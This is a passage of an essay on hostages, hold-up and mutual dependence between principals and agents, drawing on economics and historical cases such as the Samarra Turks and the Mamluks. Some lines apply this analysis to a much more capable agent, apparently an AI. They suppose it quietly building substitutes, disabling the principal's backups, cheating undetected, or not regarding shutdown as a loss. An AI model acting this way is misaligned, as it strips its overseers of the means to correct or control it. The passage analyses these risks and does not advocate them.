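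### Access as a source of power

An agent can become powerful without owning anything if the principal lets it work with something valuable. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) calls this "access" to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a set of customers. An agent with access can specialize by learning skills that are of little use without the resource. These skills tie the agent to whoever controls the resource, but they also make the agent harder to replace.

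Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that access to a resource can encourage investment better than ownership does. An agent that owns a machine has some bargaining power even if it learns nothing, because it can sell the machine or take it elsewhere. Fitting the machine to one partner would reduce what others would pay for it, so the owner may hesitate to specialize. An agent that only has access to the machine has little to bargain with until it learns to use it well.

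Under Hart and Moore's rule, an agent's specialization can benefit both the agent and the principal while making each more dependent on the other. Suppose a newcomer using the principal's equipment would bring the principal 60. While the agent's work is worth 100, the principal keeps 60 and the agent gets 40, so the principal would lose nothing by replacing the agent. Once the work is worth more than 120, the option of hiring the newcomer no longer limits the agent's pay. If the agent specializes until its work is worth 160, they split it evenly and get 80 each. The principal would then lose 20 by switching to the newcomer, and the agent would lose 80 by leaving, up from 40.

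The principal still decides who gets access to the resource, and it can give access to several people so that no one person is the only one who understands it. This costs money and may weaken each person's reason to specialize, since a colleague with the same skills could take over. In a later paper on hierarchies, Rajan and Zingales predict that firms will promote by seniority where production depends mostly on physical capital. Where it depends mostly on people, they expect firms to use an "up-or-out" system, in which experienced managers either become owners or are dismissed. Law firms and consultancies use this second system, and they seldom keep a highly skilled employee for decades without offering a share of the business.

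### Buying the partner

The most direct remedy for two locked-in firms is for one to buy the other. Klein and colleagues give the example of General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The long commitment protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment suited to GM's cars. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either firm had expected. According to Klein and colleagues, the price formula became very costly for GM, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

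Economists retold the story for two decades before Ronald Coase disputed its facts in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and Fisher had opened plants close to GM's. Coase found no good evidence of a hold-up. Benjamin Klein has continued to defend the hold-up account, but the case is now weak evidence for the general claim that firms merge to escape hold-up.

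The sociologist Robert Freeland drew a different lesson from it in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000). He argued that GM bought the company mainly to keep the services of the Fisher brothers, who ran it, and that the merger made GM more vulnerable to them. This fits the theory well. Grossman and Hart observed that earlier accounts of mergers never explained why a self-interested owner would behave any better as an employee. A buyer gets the plants and can run them with other managers if such managers exist, but it cannot buy the former owner's skill in the same way.

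### Sharing the cost of training

An employer and a worker cannot merge, but they can share the investment in the worker's firm-specific skills. Masanori Hashimoto's *Firm-Specific Human Capital as a Shared Investment* (1981) explains why they might. The two sides agree on pay before they know how productive the worker will be or what other employers will offer. Later, each knows its own circumstances better than the other does, so renegotiating is costly and the agreed pay tends to stay the same.

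Suppose training raises a worker's output at this firm from 100 to 140, while other firms would still pay only 100. If the employer pays for all the training and sets the wage at 100, the worker will leave for an offer of 101, and the two will jointly lose 39. If the worker pays for the training and earns 140, the employer will dismiss the worker when output slips to 139. At a wage of 120, the worker will turn down any outside offer below 120, and the employer will keep the worker as long as output stays above 120. They also share the cost of the training so that both will accept this split in advance.

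By Hashimoto's argument, the worker should have the larger share of the gains if outside offers vary a great deal while output is steady, because quitting is then the greater danger. By the same reasoning, a worker who will never get an outside offer needs no share of the gains to stay. The principal could then pay for all the training and keep all the return, as long as the worker could not bargain for more later. An indispensable agent usually can, so the principal may still have to share the gains to avoid disputes.

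### Long contracts

Firms that remain separate can sign a long contract before they invest. Paul Joskow studied 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987). Power stations built beside a mine had contracts that ran more than a decade longer than others, after allowing for differences in quantity and region. Contracts were also longer for larger quantities and for coal from the western United States, where mines are bigger and utilities have fewer suppliers and routes to choose from than in the east. In each case, the buyer or seller would have trouble replacing the other. The pattern supports the view that firms foresee lock-in and try to settle terms while they still have alternatives.

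A contract of this kind works better for coal than for skilled work. A court can award damages for coal that never arrives, and creditors can seize the supplier's mine. The entrepreneur in Hart and Moore's model has nothing that creditors can seize except the project, and so cannot credibly promise to work for low pay several years from now.

Even a firm contract may break down when conditions change. In *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (2009), Hart assumes that a party that gets what the contract promised will cooperate in small ways that no contract can specify, such as answering calls quickly. If one side forces a renegotiation, this cooperation ends and the relationship loses part of its value. Both sides therefore have a reason to leave the contract alone, unless conditions change so much that one side would gain from renegotiating despite the loss.

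Suppose the supplier's work is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier nothing, neither has an alternative, and the contract price is 50. If the supplier forced a renegotiation, the relationship would sour and lose a fifth of its value. The two would split the remaining 80 equally, leaving the supplier with 40, so it keeps to the contract. If the work becomes worth 160, a renegotiation would give the supplier half of 128, or 64, so it gains by forcing one.

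Hart suggests two ways to prevent this. The parties can tie the price to a public measure of market conditions, so that it rises when the work becomes more valuable. In the example, a rise to 80 would be enough to keep the supplier from reopening the contract. They can also give the buyer an asset that improves its alternative in good times. If the buyer could make 40 alone when the work is worth 160, only 88 would remain to split. The supplier would get 44 from renegotiating, so it would prefer its contract price of 50. But if the asset came from the supplier, the supplier would have a worse alternative when its costs fell, and the buyer could more easily force the price down.

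## When does the power to hurt each other keep both sides honest?

A court can enforce a contract if it can find out who broke it and if the guilty party owns something worth seizing. Where courts cannot do this, each side can instead give the other control over something it values and would lose by breaking the agreement. Economists call this a hostage, whether or not it is a person. According to *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages*, an essay on the website Forking Paths, Chinese states of the Eastern Zhou period (771–256 BC) exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes, to guarantee their agreements.

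Schelling (1980), in a book first published in 1960 as *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought game theorists should study the ancient practice of exchanging hostages. His examples of similar devices include partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who agree that one will carry the gun and the other the ammunition. He also regarded the nuclear "balance of terror" as an exchange of all conceivable hostages. The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to hold each other's children, because each side's bombs could already reach them.

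A principal and an agent who are locked in to each other have also exchanged hostages, often without meaning to. In the earlier example, either side could end the relationship, and the agent would then lose 30 and the principal 40. But mutual dependence is a less certain safeguard than an ordinary hostage, because the principal can take away the agent's 30 only by giving up its own 40, whereas a king can harm a captive prince with little direct loss to himself.

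### Why anyone would give a hostage

Suppose a principal is deciding whether to train an agent. If the agent stays afterwards, each gains 20. If the agent leaves, it gains 35 and the principal loses 10. The principal expects the agent to leave, so it provides no training and both gain nothing.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, shows how the agent can solve this problem by giving a hostage that it will lose if it breaks faith. The hostage works if

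K > T − R,

where K is what the hostage is worth to the agent, T is what the agent gets by breaking faith and R is what it gets by keeping faith. Here T − R is 15. An agent that puts up something worth 18 will stay, and because the principal can see this, it pays for the training. The agent ends up with 20 instead of nothing, so it has a selfish reason to offer the hostage.

Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house close to a new job. Taking a job with a distant employer would mean paying to move again, so the employee has a reason to stay even though no contract requires it. The purchase also suggests to the employer that the employee has no good offer coming from another city, because an employee who expected one would be reluctant to buy.

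Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe the promise. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each would have something to reveal about the other.

### The hostage must matter to the party that gives it

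Schelling thought the main drawback of exchanging hostages was that each side has to guess what the other values. Each side also has good reason to exaggerate how much it values the hostage it gives. If a king sends his daughter to an enemy's court, for example, the enemy can't be certain that the king doesn't secretly dislike her.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a king who misjudged a hostage's value. During the English civil war of the 12th century, King Stephen was attacking a castle held by a minor baron, John Marshal. John promised to surrender if no help arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons.

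A valuable hostage can also fail to secure a promise if breaking the promise is worth more. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter. Fenrir agrees only if the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth. Tyr values his hand, but the gods want the wolf bound even more, so they break their promise and Tyr loses his hand. In Raub's terms, the gain from breaking the promise, T − R, is greater than the value of the hostage, K.

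What a loss means to someone is easier to judge when their wants are familiar. Most employers can assume that an employee would hate to lose a house, but it is unclear whether an AI system would regard being shut down as a loss at all.

### The holder must have a secure hold on it

A hostage protects its holder only while the giver can't take it back. Schelling pointed out that the balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. A country that could do this would make its own cities safe from retaliation and no longer have a reason to hold back. Similarly, an agent that depends on the principal's workshop has less to lose once it has quietly built its own.

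In *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, a study of the Japanese car industry, Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006) argue that the strength of a hostage depends on its value, its durability and how easily others can observe it. A large order is valuable to a supplier, but the buyer can place a smaller one next year. Selling shares in a Japanese supplier was harder and more visible than cutting an order, so Ahmadjian and Oxley considered a shareholding the stronger commitment.

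Inspection can make it difficult for each side to protect its means of retaliation. Schelling noted that a country may need to hide its missiles to protect them from a surprise attack, while an inspector needs to know where they are. Similarly, a principal that reveals all its backups may reassure the agent that it isn't planning to end the relationship, but it also shows the agent which backups to disable.

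### The holder should gain little by keeping it

Friedman illustrates this condition with an order for 100 bushels of rice at $10 each, for delivery in a month. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller may be tempted to keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the buyer may be tempted to refuse the rice and keep the money. Friedman suggests the buyer could leave an eldest son with the seller. The seller has no use for the son, but the buyer would have a reason to pay for the rice to get him back.

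*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) used hostages to explain unusual contracts between firms. A supplier might have to spend 30 on special tools for each part and another 50 to make the part once the buyer confirms the order. If the buyer has a one in four chance of cancelling, the supplier has to charge 90 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the part would bring in less than 90, although making it would cost only 50 more.

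Now the buyer puts up a hostage worth 30, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels. The supplier can lower its price to 80, because it recovers the cost of the tools either way. The buyer would save 80 by canceling but lose 30, so it goes ahead with every part that will bring in more than 50. Both firms now have reason to make exactly the parts worth making.

This arrangement can fail if the hostage is cash. If the cost of making the part rises from 50 to 60, the supplier earns 20 by delivering it but gets 30 if the buyer cancels. The supplier could therefore gain by delivering late or doing poor work until the buyer canceled. Ahmadjian and Oxley explain in *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry* that Williamson went on to consider hostages in kind for this reason. For instance, the buyer might invest in equipment that is useless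 without this supplier's parts, so that canceling would hurt the buyer without enriching the supplier.

The safest hostage is therefore worth a great deal to its giver and very little to its holder, but it leaves the holder with little compensation if the giver breaks faith. Raub shows that when a deal may fail through bad luck or dishonesty, the holder may need some compensation to take the risk. He reports that several experiments, including Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993), found that compensating the holder had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. Holders may therefore be more trusting when they receive a cash deposit, even though it gives them more reason to cheat than a hostage they don't value.

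### The holder must be willing to carry out the threat

King Stephen spared William Marshal because he had grown fond of the boy and because killing him after John had broken the agreement would have achieved nothing. Friedman observes that John might have hesitated to cheat a king who was known to carry out such threats even when he gained nothing by it. Fenrir's threat was easier to believe because he had nothing to lose by biting down.

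A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when defied. Schelling argued that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt its maker more than its target. In one of his games, either player can win by making a threat, but each needs to face a large enough penalty for backing down. The penalty must be more than 3 for the first player and more than 4 for the second. If the only penalty available is between 3 and 4, the first player alone can make a credible threat and so wins, even though carrying it out would hurt that player more than the other.

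In the lopsided relationship described earlier, a break would cost the principal 200 and the agent only 30. Suppose the agent demands another 25 in pay. A principal with one such agent would rather pay 25 than lose 200. But if it has nine other agents who would all make the same demand after seeing it give in, giving in would cost 250. The principal then has reason to dismiss the first agent and lose 200, if doing so would discourage the rest. Schelling described unions that bargain with many employers as having this kind of advantage, because a visible retreat in one negotiation would weaken them in all the others. A principal with only one agent has no others to discourage, although it may want to protect its reputation with that agent for future disputes.

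The holder must also be willing to spare the hostage if the other side keeps its promise. In another of Schelling's games, a player who defies a threat gets 1, while a player who complies gets 4 if the threatener then shows restraint and nothing if it doesn't. The threat therefore works only with a believable promise of restraint. Similarly, an agent has little reason to behave well this year if it expects the principal to replace it next year however it behaves.

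### Accidents and false alarms

A larger hostage is not always better, because honest parties can lose their hostages too. In the training example, suppose an agent that stays has a one in five chance of losing its hostage through bad luck, and so expects to lose a fifth of the hostage's value. The hostage then has to be worth almost 19 to keep the agent honest, up from 15. If it is worth more than 100, the agent expects to lose more than the 20 it would gain from the training, and will refuse to offer the hostage. Raub's model has an upper limit of this kind only when there is some chance of losing a hostage without cheating.

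Schelling worried about the same problem between countries. A meteor or a radar fault might lead one country to send up its bombers, which the other could mistake for an attack. Schelling thought inspection should help innocent countries prove their innocence quickly, as well as catch guilty ones. A country accused of preparing a surprise attack needs to be able to show where its bombers are, because it would deny the accusation even if it were true. Schelling therefore favored setting up more inspectors and communication links than an agreement required in normal times, so that they would be available in a crisis.

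### How much temptation can a relationship withstand?

In many working relationships, the only hostage is the relationship itself. Benjamin Klein, one of the economists behind the printing-press example, argued in 1996 that such a relationship has a self-enforcing range. The relationship holds as long as each party would lose more by ending it than it could gain by cheating. If conditions change enough that one party would gain more than it loses, that party attempts a hold-up.

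Suppose a principal and an agent jointly gain 24 a year from their relationship, and each values a steady income of 1 a year at 10 today. The agent could make a one-time gain of 60 by refusing to work at a critical moment, after which the principal would end the relationship. The principal could gain 100 by taking the agent's work and refusing to pay. The agent will stay honest if its share of the yearly gain is at least 6, and the principal will if its share is at least 10. Both will therefore stay honest if the agent gets between 6 and 14 of the 24.

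The principal's business then grows, and a stoppage would do so much damage that the agent could extract 120 instead of 60. The agent now needs a share of at least 12 to stay honest. If it was getting 10, the principal has to raise its pay, but an honest arrangement is still possible. Once the agent could extract 150, it needs 15, while the principal still needs 10. Neither has become less trustworthy, but together they need 25 and there is only 24 to share, so no division of the gains will keep both honest.

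Klein explained the conflict between General Motors and Fisher Body in this way, but the logic does not depend on that disputed case.

The parties can sometimes repair such an arrangement. If the agent adds a hostage worth 20, it needs a yearly share of only 13, and the yearly gain of 24 is again enough for both. They can also reduce the temptation by dividing the work into smaller stages, so that the agent can never extract more than, say, 50 by stopping. Schelling recommended this method for a single large deal between parties that do not expect to meet again. If the business grows and the yearly gain rises from 24 to 40, the relationship can withstand the larger temptation without any repair. It is in danger when the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of staying together.

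The expected length of the relationship matters as much as the yearly gain. If both sides expect it to end in five years, 24 a year is worth only about 91 today, less than even the original temptations of 60 and 100 combined. A principal that announces a plan to replace its agent therefore weakens the agent's reason to cooperate in the meantime.

Rokkan, Heide and Wathne (2002), in *Credible Commitments in Interfirm Relationships*, looked for this effect by surveying both sides of 198 relationships between makers of building materials and their independent distributors. They expected a firm that invested heavily in one partner to invite exploitation, because it could no longer easily leave. But they expected the investment to make the partner behave better if the relationship had a long future or the two firms shared a norm of working for their joint benefit. The results strongly supported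 these predictions, though buyers and suppliers differed in some respects. The study measured bad behavior by asking firms about themselves and their partners, so its findings depend on honest answers. Still, it suggests that making oneself dependent is a risky way to win a partner's loyalty unless the partner also has something to lose.

### Does more power to hurt lead to less fighting?

If each side can do the other more damage, each has more to fear from a fight but also a more powerful weapon. Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, compared two theories about which effect is stronger. According to bilateral deterrence theory, two equally powerful parties will attack each other less often as their power grows, and unequal parties will attack more often than equal ones. Conflict spiral theory predicts the opposite in both cases, because having the means to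 punish encourages people to use them, and each punishment provokes another.

The best-known evidence for a spiral comes from a 1960 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss. Pairs of players ran imaginary trucking companies and earned more the faster they delivered their goods. The shortest routes shared a one-lane stretch of road, so one truck had to wait for the other. In some pairs, one or both players could also close a gate to block the road to the other. Over 20 trips, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2 in play money. Pairs with one gate lost about $4, and pairs with two gates lost almost $9. If one player had a gate, the other did worse with a gate than without one.

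In two experiments, Lawler and colleagues varied how much damage bargainers could do to each other. The bargainers could exchange offers, make threats and impose punishments. The results supported bilateral deterrence and generally contradicted the spiral theory.

The difference may come from what the weapons could achieve. Closing a gate in the trucking game punished the other player, but it also helped to settle who would get through first. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show why this might matter. When conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more willing to fight if it expects the other to fight, so fear can escalate in a spiral. Otherwise, each side becomes less willing to fight if it expects the other to stand firm, as in deterrence. But deterrence does not guarantee peace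 in the model, and making conflict more harmful can even encourage a challenge, because the challenger expects the other side to back down.

People may also respond to an attack by arming themselves. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize tested whether the cost of arming explains why aggression sometimes deters and sometimes provokes. In their first experiment, 120 students competed for 50 points in each of 35 rounds. A player could challenge or defer. If only one player challenged, that player took all 50 points. If both deferred, each got 15. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100, so challenging an aggressive partner was worthwhile only for a player with at least a two in three chance of winning. Players could buy a better chance of winning at a price that the researchers varied. The players did not know that a computer controlled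 their partners.

Benard and colleagues expected deterrence to work when extra power to hurt the other side was expensive and to fail when it was cheap. Across two experiments, they found support for deterrence when this power was expensive and when it was cheap, but not when its cost was in between.

*Coercion and Provocation* reports survey experiments on disputes between countries, which found strong evidence that threats and force can strengthen people's resolve, and some evidence that honor, vengeance and concern for reputation were responsible. Someone who cares about these things may fight even when the material loss outweighs the gain, so a principal that expects the prospect of material loss to deter an agent could be wrong.

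Even successful deterrence may protect only against major betrayals. Schelling discussed the argument that if two countries' nuclear forces can survive any attack, neither country would start a nuclear war over a minor act of aggression elsewhere, so threatening nuclear war would not prevent such acts. Similarly, if a principal would lose 200 by ending a working relationship, the agent may safely take small liberties worth 5 or 10 each. The principal needs milder penalties for these, such as withholding a bonus or reducing the agent's freedom for a month.

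### Hostages in the Japanese car industry

Japanese carmakers have long kept close relationships with their suppliers. Helper and Munasib (2022), in *Economies of scope and relational contracts*, used US customs records to compare Japanese and American carmakers. The Japanese firms had half as many suppliers for each part, and their relationships lasted 70% longer, after allowing for differences between products. Their suppliers often invested heavily in serving one customer without a detailed contract, which left the suppliers open to exploitation.

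Ahmadjian and Oxley argue that carmakers reassured these suppliers by buying a minority of their shares. The stake was a public commitment, so a carmaker that abandoned the supplier would damage its own reputation. Here the stronger party gave the hostage to the weaker one. The 2006 study found that carmakers held shares in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to them. Where carmakers held no shares, they tended to buy more from suppliers that devoted more capacity to them. This also made the dependence more mutual, but it was a weaker commitment than owning shares.

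The researchers then tracked 138 suppliers from 1984 to 1996, a period that included a severe slump from 1992 to 1995. During the slump, carmakers shifted orders from other suppliers to those in which they held shares. Williamson's model predicts this, since a buyer that has given a hostage should keep ordering when another buyer would cancel.

In ordinary times, however, suppliers partly owned by a carmaker had to adjust their output more often than the others to suit the carmaker's changing needs. Carmakers seem to have made up for this in other ways, because these suppliers' profits stayed relatively smooth. In interviews, executives described technical help, flexible prices and negotiations with a troubled supplier's bank. One said the company watched its suppliers' profits closely and did not want any of them to show a loss. The hostage may therefore have allowed suppliers to be more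 flexible, because they could expect compensation later.

It's hard to tell how much of this the shares explain. Carmakers chose which suppliers to invest in, and they may have protected these firms because they needed them more. The data also cover sales and profits but not separate prices and quantities. Broken commitments were so rare that there are few examples of what a carmaker suffered by breaking one.

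Two studies discussed earlier provide less evidence about hostages. The American carmakers that Gulati and Sytch surveyed gained from mutual dependence partly through closer cooperation, so fear of retaliation need not have played much of a role. The mergers that Casciaro and Piskorski studied are one way for companies to escape mutual vulnerability, since merged firms no longer need hostages. They reveal little about how companies behave when they remain vulnerable to each other.

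### When one side is much more capable

In the studies with unequal parties, one bargainer could impose a larger penalty, or one company was bigger and had more alternatives. But both sides were people, or firms run by people, with roughly similar abilities to plan, bargain and notice cheating. The results therefore cannot show what would happen if one side were far better at all three.

Such a difference could undermine the conditions for a good hostage. The more capable side might convince the other that it valued something it could easily do without, or quietly find a substitute for whatever the other side controlled. It might also cheat without being detected. Schelling noted that no penalty can enforce a promise if nobody can tell whether it was kept. In the numerical example, the agent lost the relationship after a hold-up because the principal knew about it. If the principal noticed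 only one in three attempts, the agent would expect to lose a third as much.

Studies of powerful countries suggest that greater strength can create difficulties for the stronger side too. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so. Americans' answers to questions about an imaginary dispute with China supported this theory. *Goliath's Curse* uses a model of bargaining to explain why strong countries' threats against much weaker ones often fail. A weak country that gives in may get a reputation for it and face further demands. The stronger country could offer compensation or ask for less, but it may misjudge how much the weaker one fears for its reputation.

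A weaker party may also have reason to act before the gap grows. Schelling considered a country about to obtain an unstoppable weapon for surprise attack. Its enemy might strike first in desperation, while it still has a chance. The stronger country may therefore benefit from promising in advance to give up the weapon, if it can make that promise believable.

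## Did rulers keep control of servants who had nothing of their own?

A powerful servant is less worrying if the ruler can ruin that servant and the servant can't do the same to the ruler. Many rulers tried to arrange this by giving high office to eunuchs, slaves, foreigners and members of religious minorities, who had no great estate or noble family to fall back on. Rulers expected these servants to be loyal because they would lose almost everything they had if they lost their posts.

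### Why outsiders looked safe

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Alien as a Servant of Power* (1972) that rulers turn to outsiders when they want to free themselves from the nobles and officials who limit their power. A nobleman who quarrels with the king still has his castle, tenants and relatives, while an outsider has only the king's favor. Coser thought this made the outsider totally dependent on the ruler and unable to build up any power of his own. His examples were the court Jews who served German princes in the 17th and 18th centuries and the converts from Christianity who served the Ottoman Empire at its height.

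Coser's earlier article, *The Political Functions of Eunuchism* (1964), made a similar argument about eunuchs. A eunuch could not have children, so he could not found a family that might inherit his office or compete with the ruling dynasty. But he might still have brothers and nephews.

*Pariahs, Strangers and Court-Jews* objects that Coser treated despised minorities and strangers as the same thing and stretched the idea to cover the janissaries, Ottoman soldiers whom the state had conscripted as Christian boys. These groups did depend on their rulers in different ways, since the state had taken the janissaries from their families, whereas court Jews kept theirs. According to *Overview*, an introduction from the Center for Online Judaic Studies, court Jews married into one another's families and had relatives in business across Germany, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, so it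 is an exaggeration to say that they had nothing of their own.

Jewish merchants lacked legal security. Many cities and trades excluded Jews, and billgladstone.ca's *The Court Jew (Stern)* explains that places that did admit them usually demanded heavy taxes and expensive letters of protection. A duke could lift some of these burdens. My Jewish Learning's *Court Jews* describes dukes who let their suppliers live permanently outside the ghetto, or at court with the privileges of Christian courtiers. A Christian merchant who lost the duke's business would still have the right to live in the town, but a Jewish merchant might lose that too, so the same contract gave the duke much more power over him.

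### A financier with one protector

Joseph Süss Oppenheimer was the chief financial adviser to Karl Alexander, who in 1733 became Duke of Württemberg, in southwestern Germany. The duke wanted more money than the duchy's assembly was willing to give him, and Oppenheimer helped him find it elsewhere. This made Oppenheimer useful to the duke but very unpopular with almost everyone else who had power in Württemberg.

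Karl Alexander died suddenly in March 1737. The authorities arrested Oppenheimer at once and hanged him in February 1738 after a long trial. The Australian Jewish education board BJE says the charge was subversion and presents his fate as an example of how precarious the power of court Jews was.

The arrangement worked for the duke. Oppenheimer served him to the end, and had good reason to, because the duke's enemies were also his own and were unlikely to reward him for changing sides. But his loyalty was never seriously tested, since the duke ruled for less than four years and there is no sign that anyone offered Oppenheimer a better position elsewhere. His death shows what could happen to a servant who lost his patron, but hatred of Jews also made him an easy person to blame.

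A servant who depends entirely on one patron also has reasons to behave badly. If the patron might die at any time, the servant may try to make money quickly, send some of it abroad or befriend the likely heir.

### The soldiers who chose their caliphs

The Abbasid caliphs ruled a large Islamic empire from Iraq. Al-Mu'tasim, caliph from 833 to 842, built up an army of slaves and other foreign recruits, many of them Turks from Central Asia, and moved the capital from Baghdad to Samarra. Wasif, who later became one of the Turks' leaders, was a slave working as an armorer in Baghdad when al-Mu'tasim bought him. The Turks had no estates or tribes in Iraq and lived on the caliph's pay, so by Coser's reasoning they should have been ideal servants.

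In 861 a group of Turkish officers killed al-Mu'tasim's son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. The next caliph, al-Muntasir, died within a year, possibly from poison. Much of what historians know about the following years comes from a chronicle by the scholar al-Tabari, who was a young man at the time, translated as *The Crisis of the Abbasid Caliphate* (1985).

The army's commanders met in June 862 to choose a new caliph. They had killed al-Mutawakkil and feared that any of his sons would take revenge, so they ruled the sons out. A second chronicle, quoted in a note to the translation, adds that one commander, Bugha the Elder, wanted a caliph they would all fear and respect, because he thought that under a weak one they would compete and kill one another. The others persuaded him to accept al-Musta'in, a grandson of their old patron al-Mu'tasim, by arguing that the caliphate should stay in that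 family and that the new caliph would be in their debt. Soldiers then had to swear allegiance to al-Musta'in to receive their pay.

Three years later the commanders quarreled, and al-Musta'in fled to Baghdad with Wasif and another general, Bugha al-Sharabi. The soldiers who stayed in Samarra took al-Mu'tazz out of prison and swore allegiance to him as caliph, although he was one of the sons whom the commanders had rejected in 862. They besieged Baghdad until al-Musta'in gave up the throne in 866. Al-Mu'tazz had him killed later that year.

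War made the army even harder to pay. George Saliba, who translated al-Tabari, notes that one year of government came to cost as much as two years of taxes brought in. In October 867 a crowd of soldiers demanded their wages from Wasif. He told them to take dust, because there was no money, and they killed him. The following year al-Mu'tazz caught Bugha, who had slipped away from his own camp in a small boat with two servants and no weapons. The man who brought the caliph Bugha's head received 10,000 gold coins.

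Killing a general did not solve the caliph's problem, because he still owed the army money. In July 869 the soldiers offered to kill Wasif's son Salih, who had inherited his father's command, if al-Mu'tazz would pay them. Al-Mu'tazz asked his mother for the money, and she told him she had none. The soldiers found the treasury empty as well, so the Turks joined other regiments to depose al-Mu'tazz. They had a letter of deposition drawn up in front of a judge and witnesses. Al-Tabari reports that al-Mu'tazz then went without food or water for three days before his captors sealed him in a small vault, where he died. His successor, al-Muhtadi, tried to restore the caliph's authority, but soldiers killed him within a year.

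### Depending on the treasury, not on the man

Throughout these years the soldiers still needed the caliphate, since no other source could pay them on that scale. But their pay came from the treasury, which any new caliph would control, so they could kill a caliph and expect to keep their wages. Oppenheimer could not have expected to keep his position after killing his patron, because he depended on that one man's favor and the next government did not want to employ him. An agent who needs a critical resource depends on whoever controls it, but the soldiers were armed and inside the palace, so they could decide who controlled it.

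A soldier with nowhere else to go is likelier to stay in his post when the pay is good, but he is also more dangerous when the money runs out. Suppose a soldier's full pay is 100, he could earn 10 elsewhere, and dying in a failed coup counts as 0. He has nothing to gain from a coup while the caliph pays him in full. If the caliph can pay only 20, and the soldier expects a new caliph to pay the full 100, he does better to rebel whenever the chance of success is above 20%. A soldier who could earn 70 elsewhere would do better to leave unless that chance was above 70%.

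The soldiers were often wrong to expect more from a new caliph. When al-Mu'tazz took power, they received a bonus of two months' pay instead of the customary ten. The fighting also cut off taxes, even from the country around Baghdad, so the army was reducing the revenue that paid it. The factions' shared interest in a healthy treasury did not stop this, because each had reason to grab what was left before its rivals did, much as Bugha the Elder had feared.

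The caliph could also lose any one commander more easily than he could lose the army. Al-Mu'tazz survived the deaths of Wasif and Bugha, which their enemies may have welcomed. But when several regiments acted together, he had nobody left to protect him. Rulers who choose servants because each is weak alone may overlook how strong they become as a group.

The leading soldiers, too, had relatives, followers and money within about a generation of al-Mu'tasim's reign, although he had recruited them for their lack of connections. Wasif and the elder Bugha passed their commands to their sons, and Bugha al-Sharabi married his daughter to Wasif's son Salih. When Bugha al-Sharabi left Samarra in 868, he had about a thousand men with him, and 19 pouches of gold coins and 100 of silver from his own treasury and the government's.

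Comparing Oppenheimer with the soldiers of Samarra can't isolate the effect of dependence, because he was one unarmed man and they were an army. Both stories are also famous because they ended violently. Many court financiers and slave soldiers must have served out their careers quietly, so these two cases can't show how often such servants turned on their masters.

### Slaves who became sultans

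The Samarra soldiers always looked for another member of the Abbasid family to put on the throne. Slave soldiers in Egypt took the throne themselves. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub had bought large numbers of them, known as mamluks. After he died, they killed his son and heir in 1250, and one of their commanders, Aybak, soon became sultan. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, dates the state they founded from 1250 to 1517.

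The new rulers were no safer from their colleagues than the old ones had been. LibreTexts' *The Mamluk Sultanate* reports that Aybak's wife had him strangled in 1257, and that another mamluk, Qutuz, later deposed Aybak's young son. In 1260 Qutuz's army defeated the Mongols. Days later, the commander Baybars murdered Qutuz and took his place. According to a Utah Education Network textbook, Baybars brought a caliph from the old Abbasid dynasty to Cairo to make mamluk rule look legitimate.

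Baybars also tried to keep the mamluks dependent on him by owning all the land and giving them only the right to collect taxes from parts of it. The arrangement did not last. Blaydes used landholding records to show that, over the life of the sultanate, less of the land was held as temporary grants that the sultan could take back. Mamluk sultans had risen through the same system and understood its dangers, yet they too had trouble keeping their servants dependent.

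### Did rulers last longer with independent partners?

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns differed little between the two regions in the eighth century, but after that the reigns of Christian kings grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans.

Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings got their soldiers from nobles who had land and followers of their own, so they had to bargain with these nobles and accept limits on royal power. Sultans could rely on imported slave soldiers instead, which left local notables with little to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney argue that this prevented the kind of productive conflict that made European kingdoms more stable. They suggest it may explain why the Glorious Revolution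 of 1688, in which the English Parliament replaced a king and limited the crown's powers, happened in England and not in Egypt.

Choosing servants with nothing of their own, as Coser advises, frees a ruler from the nobility but may make him less secure, because the nobles have less power to restrain him and perhaps less reason to defend him. An independent noble can refuse the king's demands, but he also has more choices than an unpaid slave soldier, because he can negotiate and go home.

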